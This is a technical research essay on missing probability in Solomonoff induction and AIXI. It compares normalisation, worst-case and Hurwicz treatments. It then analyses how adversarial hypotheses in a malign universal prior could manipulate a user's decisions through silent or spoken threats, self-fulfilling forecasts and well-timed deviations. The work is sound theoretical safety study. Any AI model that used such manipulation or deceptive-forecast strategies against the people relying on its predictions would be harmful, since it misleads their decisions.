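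Setting α to any value above zero loses the computational advantage. As programs print more, the worst-case estimate can only rise and the best-case estimate can only fall, so a blend of the two may move in either direction. The prior also provides no basis for choosing α, just as it provided none for choosing ρ.

### Rescaling the predictions

Solomonoff's own response to the gap was to normalise. For binary data, the normalised prediction for the symbol a after x is

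$$M_{\text{norm}}(a \mid x) = \frac{M(xa)}{M(x0) + M(x1)}$$

*The probability of "undefined" (non-converging) output in generating the universal probability distribution* (2008) describes normalisation as a kind of experiment. The experimenter feeds random bits into the universal machine until the output matches x, then keeps feeding it random bits until it prints a 0 or a 1. The normalised prediction is the relative probabilities of these two outcomes, ignoring runs that never print another symbol.

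Suppose a mixture gives the next symbol a 60% chance of being 0 and a 20% chance of being 1, and leaves the other 20% unassigned. A bet that pays 1 for a correct guess is then worth the following amounts.

| Treatment of the missing 20% | Bet on 0 | Bet on 1 |
|---|---|---|
| Death, after which the bet pays nothing | 0.60 | 0.20 |
| Worst case | 0.60 | 0.20 |
| Hurwicz rule with α = 1/2 | 0.70 | 0.30 |
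| Normalisation | 0.75 | 0.25 |

The Hurwicz rule with equal weights splits the missing probability evenly between the two symbols. Normalisation divides it in proportion to the mixture's existing predictions, so the programs that are still printing determine the whole forecast, even if 99% of the probability is missing.

Solomonoff normalises the mixture as a whole, while Wyeth wonders whether it would be more natural to normalise each program's predictions first and adjust the weights afterwards. Suppose two hypotheses have equal weight. The first assigns probability 1/2 to a 0 and leaves the other half unassigned, and the second is certain of a 1. The mixture gives 1/4 to 0 and 1/2 to 1, which Solomonoff's method normalises to 1/3 and 2/3. Normalising each hypothesis first gives 1/2 and 1/2. A hypothesis that leaves probability unassigned therefore loses influence over the next prediction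 under Solomonoff's method but not under the alternative. Lattimore, Hutter and Gavane (2011), in *Universal Prediction of Selected Bits*, accept that Solomonoff's version isn't the only one but consider it the most attractive, both philosophically and technically. Wyeth and Hutter see no canonical choice.

Normalisation makes the prior harder to compute, though this hardly affects prediction. An algorithm can approximate M(x) from below, but not the normalised prior. If it could, it could also bound each probability from above, because the normalised probabilities of all strings of a given length sum to one. The normalised prior would then be computable. As *Nonparametric General Reinforcement Learning* (2016) argues, one could then compute a sequence that defeats the prior at every step, much as in Putnam's construction. The normalised prior is therefore only limit computable. But predictions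 are ratios that are only limit computable with or without normalisation, so Lattimore and colleagues conclude that predicting with the normalised prior is no harder.

The normalised probability of a string is never lower than the original one, and *On the Computability of Solomonoff Induction and Knowledge-Seeking* (2015) infers that the normalised prior predicts just as well. The same paper describes a case in which the missing probability does harm, because an agent that seeks out uncertainty in order to learn can mistake the entropy of strings that stop for knowledge it could gain.

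Sterkenburg objects on different grounds, asking why someone who accepts a limit computable prior would not simply use a mixture over all the limit computable measures.

### Learning part of a sequence

Most theorems about the universal prior hold with or without normalisation. Lattimore and colleagues found an exception involving sequences such as 00 11 11 00 11, in which every second bit repeats the bit before it and the other bits are arbitrary. A person would soon learn to predict the repeated bits. But there may be no algorithm that generates the arbitrary ones, and the usual convergence guarantee doesn't apply because it requires a computable source for the whole sequence. Labelled pictures used to train a program are similar, because a fairly simple rule may connect the pictures to their labels even if no simple rule produces the pictures.

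Their positive theorem concerns a computable rule f that looks at the sequence so far and either predicts the next bit or abstains. If f predicts infinitely often on some infinite sequence and is always right, then the probability that the normalised prior gives to the correct bit tends to 1 at the places where f predicts.

The proof cuts off the output of every program that ever contradicts f at its first contradiction. All programs whose first error is at a particular bit then produce the same complete finite string, the true history followed by the wrong bit. The total weight of programs that output exactly the string y and halt is about $2^{-K(y)}$. Changing the last bit of y hardly affects K, so the weight behind the wrong bit is at most about $2^{-K(x)}$, where x is the history with the correct bit. A further theorem implies that this bound becomes negligible compared with M(x) along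 any infinite sequence.

Without normalisation the prior can fail, even on the repeated bits. The proof is a good illustration of how probability goes missing in bulk. Choose a number n and build a string z one bit at a time. Run better and better approximations of M until one of the two continuations of z turns out to have a probability above $2^{-n}$, then extend z with the other bit. Every extension discards a branch worth more than $2^{-n}$, so there can be at most $2^n$ of them. When the extensions stop, both continuations of z have probabilities of at most $2^{-n}$. Yet z itself is fairly probable, because a short program that knows n can carry out the whole procedure. That program prints z and then searches for ever for another branch to avoid, without ever finding out that it has finished. The share of z's probability that continues is at most about

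$$\frac{2^{1-n}}{2^{-K(n)}} = 2^{\,1-n+K(n)}$$

up to a constant factor. For n = 100, K(n) is at most about 13 plus a constant, which leaves a share of roughly $2^{-86}$. Almost everything is missing.

Lattimore and colleagues join infinitely many such strings, choosing each n large enough to outweigh the complexity of what came before, and then write every bit twice. In the resulting sequence, the prior infinitely often leaves at least some fixed fraction of the probability unassigned just before a repeated bit, so the probability that the unnormalised prior gives the repeated bit never converges to 1. But the correct bit always keeps at least some fixed positive probability while the wrong bit's probability shrinks towards zero, so a user who picks the likelier symbol eventually does equally well with either version of the prior.

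The positive theorem rested on an unpublished proof for more than a decade. Bauwens and Kuznetsov (2026), in *Solomonoff induction of selected bits and online classification*, report that they couldn't find a public version, and supply their own proof for a slightly narrower class of patterns, with the first bounds on the speed of learning. Suppose that a program of k bits can check whether a string fits the pattern. If $e_n$ is the normalised probability of the wrong bit at position n, and the sum runs over the positions that the pattern fixes, then

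$$\sum_n e_n^{\gamma} \le O\bigl(k^{2\gamma}\,2^{\gamma k}\bigr) \quad\text{for every } \gamma > 1$$

With γ = 1, the errors can have an infinite sum even when the sum of their squares is finite, as in the series 1, 1/2, 1/3, ..., whose squares add up to about 1.64. For a fully computable sequence, the errors add up to at most about k ln 2. The guarantee for patterns is much weaker because its bound grows exponentially with the length of the rule and doesn't cap the total error.

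Bauwens and Kuznetsov illustrate a strange consequence with two people who watch the sun rise every day, the second of whom also receives a daily message from a black box. For both, the probability that the sun fails to rise the next day shrinks towards zero. But for some sequences of messages, the second person's daily probabilities of failure add up to infinity, which implies that the sun has zero chance of rising for ever. No algorithm generates these sequences, and every computable measure assigns probability zero to the set of them.

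Wyeth takes the selected-bits theorem as support for the ignorance reading. If missing probability is unallocated belief, reassigning it to the programs that still make predictions ought to help when no hypothesis describes the data exactly, as it does here. He writes that he has never heard another sensible high-level explanation of the result. This support seems limited, however, because the same calculation fits the other reading. A normalised prediction is the probability, under the measure P, that the next symbol is *a*, given that there is a next symbol. A user who takes missing probability to be the chance of an ending would calculate the same number on learning that the sequence continues. The theorem shows that rescaling helps with data that never end, but it doesn't settle how much probability one should have given to an ending beforehand.

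This difficulty also matters less for AIXI than for a passive predictor. In an appendix, Bauwens and Kuznetsov consider an "online" prior, which takes the inputs as given and assigns probabilities only to the labels. If a k-bit program computes the labels, the prior's total error is at most k ln 2 plus a constant, even without normalisation. AIXI uses a prior of this kind, with the agent's actions as the inputs, so arbitrary actions don't worsen its predictions. The difficulty could return if the observations were arbitrary, for example if the rewards followed a simple rule from observations that no algorithm generates, because AIXI's prior has to predict the observations too.

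### The perilous environment under each rule

The perilous environment shows how much these treatments can differ. Its safe action gives a reward of 1, and its risky action gives a reward of 2 but loses half of the probability each time. Always taking the safe action has value 1 under every treatment, because no probability goes missing.

An agent that always takes the risky action reaches cycle t with probability $2^{-t}$. Credit it with a reward of m for every cycle it doesn't reach. With the same discount factors as before, $\gamma_t = 2^{-t}$, its value is

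$$\sum_{t=1}^{\infty} 2^{-t}\Bigl(2\cdot 2^{-t} + m\,(1-2^{-t})\Bigr) = \frac{2}{3} + \frac{2}{3}\,m$$

The risky policy beats the safe one when m is above 1/2. Setting m = 0 gives the familiar 2/3 for death. Wyeth and Hutter say only that the Choquet integral is larger. The other figures below follow from the formula.

| Treatment | Always risky | Always safe | Better policy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Death, valued at zero | 2/3 | 1 | Safe |
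| Worst case, possible rewards 0, 1 and 2 | 2/3 | 1 | Safe |
| Worst case, possible rewards 1 and 2 | 4/3 | 1 | Risky |
| Hurwicz rule, possible rewards 0, 1 and 2 | 2/3 + 4α/3 | 1 | Risky if α > 1/4 |
| Normalisation | 2 | 1 | Risky |

The two worst-case rows differ only in whether the agent's list of rewards includes a 0 that this environment never pays. Without the 0, the worst continuation pays 1 per cycle, the same as the safe action, so even a thoroughly pessimistic agent has no reason to avoid the risk. Normalisation removes the danger from the calculation, so the risky action is treated as paying 2 for certain.

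If the missing half represents real destruction, the agent that normalises gets an average reward of 2/3 when it could have had 1. If the model only stopped predicting and the environment keeps giving a reward of 2, the agent that treats the missing half as death gets 1 instead of 2. The semimeasure is identical in both cases, so neither agent can use it to tell which case it is in.

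## What an adversarial hypothesis gains by falling silent

In the perilous environment, probability goes missing because of how the environment works, and nobody benefits from the agent's choice. The inhabitants of an adversarial hypothesis can make it lose probability on purpose to influence a user's decision. In a silent threat, the hypothesis keeps making predictions after the action they prefer and stops after the other one. In a spoken threat, it keeps making predictions after both actions and predicts something bad after the one they dislike.

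No published theorem seems to compare the two. The thresholds and weights below are new calculations that apply the published value rules to small examples, and a few lines of algebra can check them. Each weight is a hypothesis's share when the decision is made, after updating on the data.

### One decision, two actions

Suppose a user has to choose between actions *a* and *b*. Honest hypotheses with a combined weight of 1 − w predict a future worth 0.8 after *a* and 0.5 after *b*. An adversarial hypothesis holds the remaining weight w, and its inhabitants want the user to choose *b*. Values run from 0 to 1, and the hypothesis predicts a future worth 1 after *b*. If it makes a spoken threat, it predicts a future worth 0 after *a*, and the two actions are worth

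$$V(a) = 0.8\,(1-w), \qquad V(b) = 0.5\,(1-w) + w$$

The user picks *b* when 1.3w > 0.3, which means when w is above 23.1%.

Suppose the adversarial hypothesis instead predicts nothing after *a*. On the death reading, the missing probability is worth 0, so V(a) is unchanged and the threshold is still 23.1%. The worst-case rule gives the same threshold because the worst continuation is also worth 0. Normalisation drops the adversarial hypothesis from the forecast after *a*, so V(a) is 0.8. The hypothesis can then affect the choice only through its prediction about *b*, and the value of *b*, 0.5 + 0.5w, exceeds 0.8 only when w is above 60%.

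One formula covers all these cases. Let δ be the honest hypotheses' margin in favour of *a*, here 0.3. Let D be how much more the adversarial hypothesis contributes to *b* than to *a*, per unit of its weight. The user picks *b* when

$$\frac{w}{1-w} > \frac{\delta}{D}$$

Under normalisation, a hypothesis that stops after *a* counts as though it had predicted 0.8 there, so D is only 0.2.

The table gives the threshold for w on three scales of value. On the scale from −1 to 1, the honest values stay at 0.8 and 0.5, and the spoken threat falls to −1. On the scale from 1 to 2, every living value is 1 higher than in the first case, so the honest values are 1.8 and 1.5, but death stays at 0.

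| Prediction after *a* | Values 0 to 1 | Values −1 to 1 | Values 1 to 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Spoken threat | 23.1% | 13.0% | 23.1% |
| Silence, read as death worth 0 | 23.1% | 23.1% | 13.0% |
| Silence, worst case | 23.1% | 13.0% | 23.1% |
| Silence, Hurwicz rule with α = 1/2 | 37.5% | 23.1% | 37.5% |
| Silence, normalised | 60% | 60% | 60% |

An adversarial hypothesis gains by falling silent only when the user values silence below the worst future the hypothesis could predict. In the table, this happens only under the death reading with values from 1 to 2. On the scale from −1 to 1, death is in the middle of the range, so stopping is a weaker threat than predicting −1.

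The threat and the promise contribute separately. A hypothesis that agrees with the honest hypotheses about *b* and only threatens after *a* needs a weight of 37.5% on the first scale. One that agrees about *a* and only makes the promise needs 60%, the same as silence under normalisation. A user who normalises therefore treats silence as agreement with the other hypotheses, and a silent threat without a promise doesn't affect this user at any weight below 100%.

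Weights in a universal prior change by powers of two, so the gaps between these percentages amount to only a few bits of program length. The adversarial hypothesis has 0.15 times the honest weight at the 13.0% threshold, 0.3 times at 23.1%, and 1.5 times at 60%. The difference between 13.0% and 23.1% is therefore one bit, and normalisation puts the adversary at a disadvantage of about 2.3 bits. Published estimates of adversarial weight differ by far more than that. For this user, the treatment of missing probability matters only if the lengths of the adversarial and honest programs are within a few bits of each other.

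A smaller honest margin lowers all the thresholds. If the honest hypotheses preferred *a* by only 0.001, a spoken threat and a promise on the first scale would succeed at a weight of about 0.1%. The ratio between speech and silence under the death reading would not change, because it depends only on D.

The inhabitants also have to guess which rule the user follows. A spoken threat has the same effect under every rule, since it leaves no gap to interpret. With a weight of 30% and values from 0 to 1, it succeeds against all the users in the table. A silent threat of the same weight fails against the user who normalises and the one who follows the Hurwicz rule.

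### Moving the zero point

The last column of the table comes from the fixed value of death that Martin and colleagues point out. If the designer adds c to the original values, the threshold for a silent threat under the death reading becomes

$$w > \frac{0.3}{1.3 + c}$$

while the threshold for speech stays at 23.1%. With c = 1 the silent threat needs 13.0%. With c = 99, so that living values run from 99 to 100, it needs only 0.3%. A silent hypothesis then has as much leverage as a speaking one with 100 times its weight relative to the honest hypotheses, which is worth about 6.6 bits. A shift of about a million would be worth 20 bits.

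Negative rewards turn silence into a bribe. Subtract 2 from the original values, so that living futures are worth between −2 and −1 and the honest hypotheses predict −1.2 after *a* and −1.5 after *b*. The adversarial hypothesis now does best by stopping after *b*. If it also predicts the worst living future after *a*, then

$$V(a) = -1.2\,(1-w) - 2w, \qquad V(b) = -1.5\,(1-w)$$

and the user picks *b* when w is above 13.0%. A spoken promise of the best living future, worth −1, would need 23.1%. Stopping after *a* would backfire, because it would make *a* look better. Martin and colleagues' theorem about suicidal agents is the extreme case, in which the agent is certain that the action ends its percepts.

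If the designer subtracts only 1, living values range from −1 to 0. A silent bribe and a spoken promise then work equally well, and both need 23.1%.

These shifts do not affect worst-case users, but the list of possible rewards does. Adding a reward of −99 to the list lowers the threshold to 0.3% whether a hypothesis falls silent or keeps predicting, since one that keeps predicting can now predict −99. The addition strengthens threats in general without giving silence an advantage.

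### The last hypothesis still predicting

Normalisation does well in the table because the adversarial hypothesis is the one that stops. It can fail when the honest hypotheses stop. Suppose they all stop after *b*, and an adversarial hypothesis of weight 0.001 predicts a future worth 1 there. Normalising raises that hypothesis's weight to 1, so the user values *b* at 1 and prefers it to *a*, which is worth 0.8. Under the death reading or the worst-case rule, *b* is worth 0.001, and the user stays with *a*.

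Now let some of the honest hypotheses, with a combined weight of h, go on predicting a future worth 0.5 after *b*. The normalised value of *b* is

$$V(b) = \frac{0.001 \times 1 + h \times 0.5}{0.001 + h}$$

| Honest weight h that still predicts after *b* | V(b) | Choice |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.00 | *b* |
| 0.0005 | 0.83 | *b* |
| 0.001 | 0.75 | *a* |
| 0.01 | 0.55 | *a* |

The user is safe once h passes about 0.00067, which is two thirds of the adversary's weight. So the honest hypotheses don't need to hold much of the original probability, but enough of them must still be predicting.

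If the true environment is computable and never ends, the mixture contains it, and it predicts a percept after every action, so its weight counts towards h. The danger is greater when no honest hypothesis predicts another percept. Suppose that *b* means cutting the agent's own power supply, and that the honest hypotheses correctly predict that its percepts will end. A user who normalises then discards their forecasts and relies on the one hypothesis that predicts a splendid future.

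Lattimore and colleagues constructed strings after which the prior leaves almost all the probability unassigned, so a forecast can depend on the small remainder. This doesn't show that an adversary holds that remainder, because the construction discards short programs whether or not they are adversarial. It also depends on choosing the data to defeat the prior. An adversarial hypothesis can't choose what the user observes, though it might benefit if the user happened to observe such a string.

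Normalising each program before mixing, the alternative that Wyeth considers, doesn't help here. A program that has stopped completely has no predictions to rescale, so it still drops out of the mixture.

A more recent construction avoids the problem by letting stopped programs keep their votes. Kusum (2026), in *Solomonoff Induction with Reflective Oracles*, studies programs that can consult a reflective oracle, the hypothetical device from the debate about self-reference. For each program and history, the oracle also fixes a completed probability q that the next bit is 1. If the program prints 1 with probability λ(1) and 0 with probability λ(0), then

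$$\lambda(1) \le q \le 1 - \lambda(0)$$

A program that prints 1 with probability 0.2 and 0 with probability 0.6 gets a q between 0.2 and 0.4, while a program that prints nothing can get any q from 0 to 1. Wyeth observes in a footnote to *I “invented” semimeasure theory and all I got was imprecise probability theory* that choosing an oracle amounts to choosing a member of the credal set.

Kusum treats sequences of bits without actions, but the idea carries over to the example. If the oracle's completion gives the silent hypothesis a future worth v after *a*, the threshold is 0.3/(1.3 − v). This is 23.1% when v = 0 and 60% when v = 0.8, and when v = 1 the user never picks *b*. An adversarial hypothesis therefore never poses a stronger threat by falling silent than by making predictions. When the honest hypotheses stop after *b*, they keep 99.9% of the weight, so the adversary can move the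 forecast by at most 0.001. The oracle determines the predictions of the other 99.9%, though, and they are not guaranteed to be sensible.

This construction keeps normalisation's main advantage. Kusum proves that the resulting predictor learns any computable rule that governs only some of the bits, including rules that give probabilities for those bits. The sum of its expected squared errors is at most (K + C) ln 2 / 2, where K is the length of the rule's description and C is a constant. Whether Solomonoff's own normalised prior can learn such probabilistic rules remains open.

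### Threats that nobody makes

A universal prior contains spoken threats even without agents behind them. The best-known published case is the dogmatic prior, which penalises any deviation from a chosen policy. Leike and Hutter give the threatening environment a weight of 1/2 and an ordinary universal mixture a weight of ε/2. As long as the agent follows the policy, the threatening environment has 1/(1 + ε) of the total weight. With ε = 0.1 that is 91%, so a deviation is worth at most 0.091, and the agent follows the policy whenever it expects more than 0.1 from doing so.

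Under the death reading, the threat would work just as well if the environment stopped after a deviation. It would still contribute zero to the value of deviating, and the rest of Leike and Hutter's proof would go through unchanged. The worst-case rule gives the same result when the lowest possible reward is 0. After normalisation, an environment that stops has no effect, because the whole forecast after a deviation comes from the ordinary mixture, but the threat still works if the environment keeps producing output.

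The dogmatic environment has half the weight because a theorist assigned it that much. Wyeth argues that programs of this kind also have noticeable weight on ordinary machines, at least after simple histories. His program behaves normally until it reaches a history x. From then on, it outputs the percept that leaves open the lowest possible utility. Compared with a program that keeps behaving normally, it needs extra bits only to recognise x and to work out which percept is worst. If both tasks have short descriptions, the universal prior gives the worst continuation of x a substantial probability.

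The remark requires three conditions. First, an algorithm must be able to compute the lowest utility still possible after any history. Second, this minimum must not depend on the agent's actions, since the program controls only the percepts. If the utility function penalised the agent for pressing a certain button, for example, no sequence of percepts could guarantee that the agent pressed it. Third, the history x must be simple. Wyeth presents the result as a claim with a sketched proof, and wants a version with weaker assumptions. By the same reasoning, the best continuation of x gets substantial probability if an algorithm can compute the highest utility still possible.

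For an agent that adds up rewards from 0 to 1, the worst continuation is "reward 0 from now on", which takes very few bits to specify. The trigger takes more, because an important decision usually comes after a long and complicated history. A copy of the honest program that switches to zero reward at a typical step near a billion lowers the value of an action by only about a billionth. The effect could be noticeable if the switch happens at a step with a short description, such as 2²⁰.

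A program that predicts disaster regardless of what the user does still wouldn't change the choice, because it lowers the value of both actions equally. The same holds for a program that stops regardless of what the user does. A program has to treat the two actions differently to affect the choice, and accidental threats of this kind largely offset one another because a program that stops after *a* usually has a counterpart of similar length that stops after *b*. Suppose each kind has 20% of the weight and otherwise agrees with the honest hypotheses. Under the death reading, *a* is worth 0.8 × 0.8 = 0.64 and *b* is worth 0.5 × 0.8 = 0.40. The gap has narrowed, but the user still picks *a*. To reverse the choice, the programs that stop after *a* would need more than 50% of the weight while the other kind stayed at 20%.

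The balance need not be exact. Lattimore and colleagues' proof requires that changing the last bit of a string hardly affects its complexity, but this holds only up to a constant that depends on the universal machine and could be large. For instance, a machine might make it easier to stop on receiving a 1 than a 0, and whichever action the designer coded as 1 would then look more dangerous.

Deliberate silence has no such counterweight, because the inhabitants choose which action to punish and when. Accidental stops cluster at points that are simple to describe, while deliberate ones would come at important decisions, where an accidental program would need a long description of when to stop. If a large share of the probability went missing after just one of two ordinary actions, at an unremarkable step in a complicated history, accident would be a poor explanation. But the missing probability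 isn't marked as deliberate or accidental, and under each of these rules, the two kinds of silence have the same effect on the decision if they have equal weight.

### Outcomes that are hard to describe

Wyeth's program has to specify what would be worst for the user. When utility is a sum of rewards, this takes very few bits, so a program that stops is barely shorter than one that predicts the worst. Wyeth and Hutter extend AIXI to much more general utility functions, and for some of these the worst outcome is hard to describe. A user who assumes the worst when a program stops can then give that program a real advantage over one that has to describe the worst outcome.

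Suppose that the user loses everything if the next observation is one particular patternless string of 20 bits, and loses nothing otherwise. A program that predicts this string has to contain it, which makes the program 20 bits longer. Guessing at random is no better, since a random string matches about one time in a million. A program that stops doesn't need to contain the string, because the worst-case rule uses the user's utility function to find the worst possible continuation and treats stopping as a total loss.

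Suppose a program needs d extra bits to describe the worst continuation, given everything else it contains. The silent version then has about $2^d$ times the weight of the spoken one, which is a factor of 1,048,576 when d = 20. With that factor, consider a hypothesis that makes threats but no promises, and suppose its silent version just reaches its threshold of 37.5%, or 0.6 times the honest weight. The spoken version has about 0.0000006 times the honest weight and lowers the value of *a* by less than a millionth. This case can far outweigh all the differences in the table.

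Several things keep the saving small in practice. Under Wyeth's conditions, a program can include the utility function and search for the worst percepts itself, so d is at most about the length of the shortest program for computing the lowest utility still possible. Futures nearly as bad as the worst may also take few bits to describe. If one such future is worth 0.1, a threat to bring it about succeeds at 42.9%, compared with 37.5% for the worst outcome, a difference of about a third of a bit of weight. A hypothesis gains a lot by falling silent only if every future with a short description is fairly good for the user and the terrible ones take many bits to specify. The 20-bit string was built to have this property, but ordinary disasters such as permanent darkness or endless noise probably take few bits to describe.

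Stopping also doesn't shorten the description of a hypothesis that makes *b* look better than it does under the honest forecast. Such a hypothesis has to predict something good after *b*, and its description must include that prediction in full. Under the worst-case rule, stopping after *b* would only make *b* look worse.

Simulated agents complicate the count because their program doesn't have to include what they can work out. If they can discover the 20-bit string by studying the user, a spoken threat adds nothing to the program's length. If they identify the string only with probability p, the weight of their spoken threat is multiplied by p, a loss of log₂(1/p) bits. Staying silent would save one bit for agents who are right half the time and all 20 for agents with no information.

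*Am I confused about the malign universal prior argument* objects that agents in a computable world can't simulate a user of an incomputable prior. If so, they may know too little about the user to find the worst outcome. Silence would then help them, since they would only need to know which action to punish. But they must already have predicted the user's observations well enough to keep their weight, and agents who can do that will often know what the user fears. Silence helps most against a user whose utility function leaves few traces in the data.

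Silence can have a similar advantage when the user interprets missing probability as death. If this user gives some endings a very low value, a program can bring about an outcome the user considers terrible just by stopping. Under normalisation, a program saves nothing by stopping.

### Withholding output and writing it

Simulated agents can't fall silent on many output channels, though silence might seem easier than writing a message. Xu's example in *The Solomonoff Prior is Malign* is a program that simulates our universe and, every hour from the year 2100, prints 1 if there is a cubic metre of iron on the Moon and 0 if there isn't. People could control this channel by moving the iron, but if they took it away, the program would print zeros. The output would continue even if the whole civilisation died out.

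Other channels print only when something triggers them. In the discussion attached to *Response to what does the universal prior actually look like*, Christiano imagines a civilisation that looks for output rules that respond only to conditions that have never occurred naturally. Its members then run extreme high-energy experiments to push the underlying machine into a state where it prints a bit. They could fall silent by ending the experiments.

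An adversarial hypothesis would gain less by falling silent than it appears. Any program that still has weight at the decision has printed the user's whole history correctly, so its agents can write the next symbol about as reliably as they wrote the earlier ones. Discounting also limits how long they need to keep writing. With the factors $\gamma_t = 2^{-t}$, the first ten cycles carry 99.9% of the value.

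The silence has to last forever, because a program that prints its next symbol after a trillion years makes the same prediction as one that prints it at once. The agents would have to make sure that nothing ever triggered the channel again, including natural events after their civilisation had gone. A stray event would make the program assign probability to an accidental percept, reducing the missing probability by that amount. By contrast, to write a message, the agents have to control the channel only while they use it.

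Cohen's model, with three equally likely output instructions for each of its 80 situations, gives a sense of the cost. Suppose that the world keeps passing through ten of these situations after the agents stop. The output ends only if all ten say "do nothing", which has a probability of

$$3^{-10} = \frac{1}{59{,}049}$$

or a cost of about 16 bits. This overstates the difficulty for the channels that matter most. Agents can use a channel from the start only if it printed nothing before they arrived, and Cohen's estimates already charge them about 18 bits for that. A channel that natural events left alone for billions of years may well stay quiet for billions more, though in a universe that runs forever, even a very rare trigger is likely to occur eventually.

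A silent threat also works only if the user's action can reach the agents. AIXI's hypotheses receive actions as input, so a program that contains agents must include a rule for placing each action somewhere in their world, and the agents have to notice it and recognise what it means. Honest hypotheses need an input rule too, so this doesn't clearly put the agents at a disadvantage. The agents would need the rule just as much if they spoke the threat.

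With a passive predictor, the user might instead record actions as symbols in the sequence and ask what would follow each one. The agents can then leave a gap after *a* only if their program prints *a* and stops. If it prints *b* instead, it contradicts *a* and drops out as soon as the user considers what would follow *a*, which has the same effect as silence under normalisation. To leave the gap, the agents must therefore put part of their program's weight on the action they want to prevent, and that part can't support a promise about *b*.

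## What experience does to threats and to missing probability

The thresholds for silent and spoken threats concern a hypothesis's share of the weight at a single decision. A hypothesis keeps its share only while it predicts well. A user might therefore hope to eliminate the adversarial hypotheses by feeding the prior enough data before relying on it for anything important.

### The cost of deviating

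John Wentworth, an AI alignment researcher, made this objection in a review of Xu's essay. In *The Solomonoff Prior is Malign*, Xu concedes that manipulators can't predict well in every world, but replies that they only need to do so in worlds where they could gain influence. Wentworth thinks specialising in those worlds doesn't help, because with enough data the prior is guaranteed to predict as well as the best program in every computable world. Manipulators can influence someone only by departing from the best forecast, and they lose weight to it whenever they do.

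How long this takes depends on their head start. Suppose an honest hypothesis predicts every symbol with certainty, and the manipulators start 400 bits ahead of it, as in Christiano's invented example. Each time they give the true symbol a probability of 1/2, they lose one bit. They could do this 400 times before the honest hypothesis caught up, and after 410 times they would have about 0.1% of the combined weight. They could also use up the whole lead on one decision. Wentworth admits that nobody knows how much data is enough, because the guarantee contains a constant that no algorithm can compute.

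One commenter replied that manipulators could deviate only on important decisions where the user never gets feedback. In Matolcsi's example, a government that hands over its territory never finds out how the war would have gone, so no observation counts against a false forecast of defeat. Wentworth liked this framing and added that users must be able to tell which answers are right for every class of decision a manipulator could recognise, or they can't assemble the data that would expose it. The commenter pointed out that even perfect hindsight comes too late if the first bad forecast causes a catastrophe.

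### Worlds that respond to the forecast

Wentworth's own reservation is that the guarantee covers only computable worlds, and the prior isn't computable. A world that contains a second copy of the predictor, or that reacts to its predictions, may therefore fall outside the guarantee. For example, someone could run a copy to find out what the original will predict, then make the opposite happen every time.

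Self-fulfilling forecasts are more useful to a manipulator. Suppose honest hypotheses with 80% of the weight assign a 5% chance to a bank failing, while an adversarial hypothesis with the other 20% assigns a 100% chance. The combined forecast is 0.04 + 0.20 = 0.24, or 24%. If depositors withdraw their money whenever the forecast exceeds 20%, the adversarial hypothesis causes the bank to fail, and its weight rises to 0.20/0.24, or 83%. The honest hypotheses can't model the depositors exactly, because the depositors respond to the combined forecast, which no program can calculate.

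Wentworth concludes that manipulation is a problem with the prior in particular environments, and expects it to disappear once theorists better understand predictors that are part of the world they predict. The commenter doubts this because a predictor built on a reflective oracle seems to have the same problem.

Wentworth also counts AIXI as an exception, because its data depend on its actions. However, the error bound still applies to AIXI if the environment is computable, because AIXI's hypotheses take the actions as given. Leike and Hutter state the narrower result that AIXI learns to predict the value of its own actions correctly, but generally not the value of actions it doesn't take. Wentworth's exception applies more directly to the variant of AIXI in Wyeth and Hutter's paper on embeddedness, where the universal prior has to predict the actions as well as the percepts. The agent's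 policy may be incomputable, in which case the combined sequence isn't guaranteed to have a computable source.

### A budget for missing probability

For the actions that AIXI does take, the convergence guarantee also limits how much probability can go missing. The limit follows in a few lines. Let μ be a computable environment that never ends, and let $L_t$ be the share of the prior's probability that is missing at step t. Rescale the prior's predictions to sum to one, and call the result q. The relative entropy between μ and the prior, which is the average logarithm of the ratio between their probabilities, then splits into two parts:

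$$\sum_a \mu(a)\ln\frac{\mu(a)}{\xi(a)} \;=\; \sum_a \mu(a)\ln\frac{\mu(a)}{q(a)} \;+\; \ln\frac{1}{1-L_t}$$

All the probabilities here are for the next symbol, given the history. The first part on the right is the cost of wrong predictions, which is never negative. The second is the cost of making too few. Dominance caps the expected total of the left side over all time at K(μ) ln 2, and −ln(1 − L) is never less than L, so

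$$\sum_{t=1}^{\infty}\mathbf{E}[L_t] \;\le\; \sum_{t=1}^{\infty}\mathbf{E}\bigl[-\ln(1-L_t)\bigr] \;\le\; K(\mu)\ln 2$$

For a source with a 1,000-bit description, the missing shares add up to at most 693. Over a trillion steps, the average share is below one part in a billion. But the bound doesn't restrict when the losses occur, and a large loss uses up a disproportionate part of the allowed total. If the source produces one fixed sequence, the following limits apply.

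| Share missing at each affected step | Cost per step | Most steps the budget allows |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | 0.01 | about 69,000 |
| 50% | 0.69 | 1,000 |
| 90% | 2.30 | 301 |
| 99.9% | 6.91 | 100 |

This doesn't protect a user who has one decisive question, because the bound allows the whole budget to be used up on that step, leaving only $2^{-1000}$ of the probability assigned.

Wrong predictions count toward the same limit on total log loss as missing probability. Suppose one hypothesis has a share w of the weight and all the others predict the next symbol correctly. The prior's log loss on that symbol is −ln(1 − w) whether the hypothesis stops or predicts the wrong symbol, and in both cases the hypothesis is eliminated when the symbol arrives.

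### Simple moments become rare

In *Changing my mind about Christiano's malign prior argument*, Wyeth considers when the losses can occur. He supposes that Adversaria intervenes in its simulations only after "pivotal moments", and that these moments have low Kolmogorov complexity. Because the number of short descriptions is limited, pivotal moments must eventually become infrequent. As they pass without any intervention, the user should learn that it isn't in a simulation where anyone intervenes.

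Wyeth concedes that this is slow. The weights $2^{-K}$ sum to at most one, so at most $2^k$ moments have a complexity of k bits or less. For k = 30, that is about 1.07 billion moments. At one moment per second, every second of the first 34 years could be pivotal under this bound, and the bound guarantees a proportion of 1% or less only after about 3,400 years.

The adversarial hypothesis also loses weight slowly if it gives the threatened interventions a low probability, so simulators can sustain a weak threat for longer than a strong one. If it gives each pivotal moment a 1 in 1,000 chance of an intervention, then 1,000 uneventful moments leave it with 37% of its weight relative to a hypothesis that predicts no interventions, a loss of about 1.4 bits. If it put the chance at one half, it would lose ten bits in ten uneventful moments.

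Wei Dai's suggestion was that simulators could keep their weight by shutting down replicas after an intervention and starting new ones from the user's undisturbed state. This seems to postpone the loss without preventing it. The prior gave each later replica its weight at the outset, and the pointers to all of them share a total of at most one. Let $p_n$ be the weight of the replicas in which the intervention comes at moment n. After N uneventful moments, the weight still behind an intervention is

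$$\sum_{n>N} p_n$$

and this tends to zero, because the whole series has a finite sum. But it can take an extremely long time to do so. If $p_n$ is roughly $2^{-K(n)}$, the remainder shrinks more slowly than any computable function that tends to zero, because there is always some far later moment, such as step $10^{100}$, with a very short description.

### Survival looks like safety

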